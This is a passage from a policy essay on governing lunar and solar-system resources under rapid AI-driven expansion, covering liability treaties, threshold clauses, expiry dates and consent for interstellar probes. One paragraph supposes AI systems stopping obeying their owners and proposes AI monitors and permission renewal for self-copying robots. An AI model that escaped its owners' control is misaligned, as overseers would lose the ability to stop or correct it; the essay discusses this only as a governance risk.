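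Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty sets a fairly clear general rule that a state is responsible for its companies' activities in space, whether a person or a program chose where to dig. All three regimes keep that rule. JURIST's *The Lunar Jurisdictional Trap*, an opinion piece by the AI governance advocate Vishal Sharma, criticizes the lack of a mechanism for holding an algorithm accountable, but none is needed if the state is responsible for the algorithm's actions.

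Sharma's point about compensation is better. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a victim of damage in space has to prove fault, and a state could argue that an unpredictable error by an opaque AI system was nobody's fault. The victim could reply that people were at fault for testing the system badly or failing to supervise it, but this would be hard to prove because the operator would have the records. Legal criteria for attributing liability and responsibility were still a topic for a talk in April, according to the programme in IISL's *2026 Annual Space Law Symposium Main Points* (2026).

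Sharma wants strict liability for autonomous systems, which would make a state pay without proof of fault. His example is a leak from the nuclear power plant that Russia plans to put on the Moon by 2035. Strict liability would suit that case, but it would not help if the machines worked as intended and took all the ice.

The Moon Agreement and the building blocks deal better with autonomous machines than with the speed or scale of expansion. Robots that build other robots complicate liability, because the Liability Convention makes the launching state pay for damage by its space objects, and a robot made from lunar iron was never launched. The Moon Agreement avoids part of this problem because its parties keep jurisdiction over their equipment on the Moon, wherever it was made. They also recognize that more detailed liability rules may be needed as activity increases. The building blocks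 would give states jurisdiction over products made in space and used in mining.

Supervision would be harder to maintain than legal responsibility. A licensing office cannot inspect a fleet that doubles every three months, but it could require AI monitors and tamper-resistant logs. It could also require robots to stop copying themselves unless people renewed their permission. No regime contains such a rule, though a state could treat it as part of the continuing supervision it is already required to provide. If the AI systems stopped obeying their owners, the state might be unable to stop the digging even if it owed compensation.

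### Why an agreed text could still matter

Expansion would have to begin with rocket launches, and nobody can hide a large one. Very few organisations could carry enough machinery to the Moon to start an industry there. SpaceX already launches most of the world's payload mass, so conditions in American licences would apply to most early missions. The United States and China could agree on much with each other before seeking consensus among the 110 members of COPUOS.

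Factories and power plants take longer to build than software takes to improve. MacAskill points out in Forethought's essay that industrial growth is also visible, which gives governments more ways to slow it. The first doublings of industry on Earth could therefore serve as a warning.

An agreed text would give governments a starting point when the warning came. The Hague building blocks are not binding, yet Riordan and colleagues describe them as a key reference in the UN negotiations. Clear wording could also help countries act together. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if an exclusive grab for resources clearly violated international law, other states would be more likely to intervene while they still could.

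A UN text in 2027 would matter mainly because governments could copy it into their first mining laws and space agencies could put it into contracts for the lunar missions planned around 2030. The review clause is less promising, since one objection could stop any revision.

The working group could use its final report to recommend preparing limits on sunlight collection or the destruction of celestial bodies. Members would find this easier to accept than a new principle, because they would be agreeing only to study the problem. According to UNOOSA, delegates are scheduled in 2026 to gather views on further rules and next steps, and the committee is due to adopt the report in 2027.

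In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, mostly because of their correspondence with senior international civil servants. A set of voluntary principles would fall well short of that. It could still set a precedent, and precedents in space law can last a long time. The Outer Space Treaty has been in force almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

### Why it might make no difference

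The United States, the country most likely to lead an expansion, would also license the companies carrying it out. American officials could restrain SpaceX to protect American interests, but they would have less reason to do so to protect China's. Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) discusses whether the United States could use its lead in launches to lock rivals out of space. On the separate question of whether space dominance could break nuclear deterrence, Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but not use it. In either case, rivals would rely much more on American restraint than on a UN text.

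Watching launches would also become less informative. Once a lunar factory could make most of its own equipment, it might double in size while receiving only a few crates of computer chips. Satellites could still photograph it, but countries that objected could no longer stop its growth by stopping rockets.

MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that advanced AI could make its users extraordinarily skilled at finding loopholes and interpreting rules in their own favour. Vague terms such as "due regard", "rational" and "harmful interference" would be especially easy to exploit in this way.

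The contest might be over before large-scale mining began. A commenter on the forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* thought the first builder of a swarm of solar collectors would have a good chance of a decisive lead, "if it isn't already decided by AGI" (AI as capable as people). The winner could then write its own rules for space.

Another objection is that early work would be wasted because a trustworthy superintelligence would design better rules than today's diplomats. This is a good reason to leave some details open, but not to postpone all the work, because its advice could not restore the earlier bargain once one country had taken the resources.

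Once a country is far ahead, these objections together outweigh the case for the texts. The texts are more likely to have influence before then, while launches still limit expansion and the outcome is uncertain.

### Clauses that take effect at a threshold

States that see rapid expansion as unlikely might accept strict rules that apply only if it happens. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose "if... then" agreements that would take effect when an intelligence explosion began, or when the space economy reached 1 per cent of the Earth's. They suggest dating the start of an intelligence explosion to the point at which AI does half the work of machine learning researchers.

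A trigger tied to AI research would give the most warning, since it could go off before anyone had mined anything. It would also be hard to apply, because the AI companies would have the data and the share would depend on which tasks they counted.

The economic trigger needs a better definition. *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (Elvis and Milligan, 2019) puts the space economy at about $300 billion and world output a few years earlier at $71.6 trillion. The space economy is therefore already 0.4 per cent of world output, nearly all of it from satellites and services on the ground. A boom in satellite internet could push it past the 1 per cent threshold without any asteroid mining. The clause should count only production that uses materials or energy gathered beyond Earth orbit.

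Elvis, an astrophysicist, and Milligan, a philosopher, propose that, as long as growth is exponential, people should use no more than one eighth of the solar system's exploitable materials. The limit applies to the total, so someone could still consume a small asteroid whole. It would also leave a great deal to use, because an eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is more than a million times the Earth's known ore reserves.

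They chose an eighth because it leaves three doublings before everything is gone. At 3.5 per cent annual growth, people would reach the limit after about 400 years and have another 60 to change course. If use doubled every year they would have three years, and if it doubled every three months they would have nine months. To leave *T* years for a response when use doubles every *d* years, the limit has to take effect at this fraction of the total:

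*2^(−T/d)*

If a response took six years, as the UN's did, the limit would have to be 1/64 with yearly doubling, and about one part in 17 million with doubling every three months. Elvis and Milligan warn that a lower limit makes it harder to predict when the resources will run out, which could lead to accusations of crying wolf. That concern is reasonable at ordinary growth rates, but with rapid growth the danger of acting too late is greater. Their limit also applies mostly to solid bodies, so sunlight would need a separate one.

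Negotiators would have to decide what happens if production reaches the threshold before the detailed rules are finished. The seabed's two-year clause favours the applicant, because once the two years have passed the Council must consider its plan even without finished rules. A space clause could instead hold production at the threshold until states agreed to raise it, which would give the leader a reason to negotiate. To prevent one small country from blocking any increase, the parties could decide by a large majority that included the main space powers.

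The Moon Agreement's parties could write such a clause into their promised regime, but it would bind only them. A licence condition would be quicker. The United States could authorise a company to mine up to a certain tonnage a year and require a new review before it mined more, with an understanding that China would do the same.

### Expiry dates

Forethought's essay recommends that new laws and institutions lapse unless states renew them, perhaps after 20 years. Its example is Intelsat, which began under interim agreements. Countries began negotiating permanent agreements after five years, and these took effect four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join the US-led project.

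The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 included a provision for review after 30 years. Forethought thinks this provision may have made the treaty possible, because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctic resources would be. Governments are similarly uncertain about the value of lunar ice.

Calendar dates are a poor basis for deadlines during rapid growth, because an economy that doubled every year would be about a million times larger after 20 years. MacAskill suggests measuring time by the amount of computation done instead, and a space agreement could similarly expire after a set number of doublings in production.

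Forethought notes that expiry may also lead countries to race to strengthen their position before a deal ends, and the stronger one will get better terms the second time. The answer may be to put expiry dates on permissions but not on limits. A government would have to bargain again when its company's right to mine lapsed, but the leading country could escape a ban on consuming planets just by waiting for it to expire.

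### Consent for missions beyond the solar system

MacAskill and Moorhouse also want states to allow missions to other stars only with a high degree of international consensus. They have in mind small probes carrying the information and machinery to start a new civilisation. They calculate that sending ten billion one-kilogram probes at 99 per cent of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun emits in a minute.

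No pursuer could overtake such interstellar probes by much, if at all, and settled star systems might be easy to defend, so whoever launched first could keep what they reached. The case for requiring prior consent is therefore stronger for interstellar missions than for lunar mines, which other states could still visit and dispute.

The Moon Agreement applies only within the solar system, and the Hague group wrote its building blocks with nearer resources in mind, so a consent rule would be new law. 80,000 Hours thinks states might agree more easily on such distant matters because they care less about gains that are centuries away, though it doubts that experience supports this. The argument also weakens if governments start to believe that AI could make these launches possible within decades, which is a reason to propose the rule soon.

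Restrictions on interstellar missions should not stop ordinary science. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) discusses Breakthrough Starshot, a plan to use a laser to send hundreds or thousands of tiny probes towards Alpha Centauri. MacAskill would exempt missions that others had verified as scientific. Inspectors would have to examine the probes before launch, since he and Moorhouse think even a ten-gram craft might carry enough to start a settlement.

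Requiring full consensus would let a single government forbid interstellar settlement forever. Requiring a large majority and setting a fixed date to reconsider the rule would be safer. Waiting would do little harm compared with a mistake, because states could lift a ban later but could not recall a probe travelling at nearly the speed of light.
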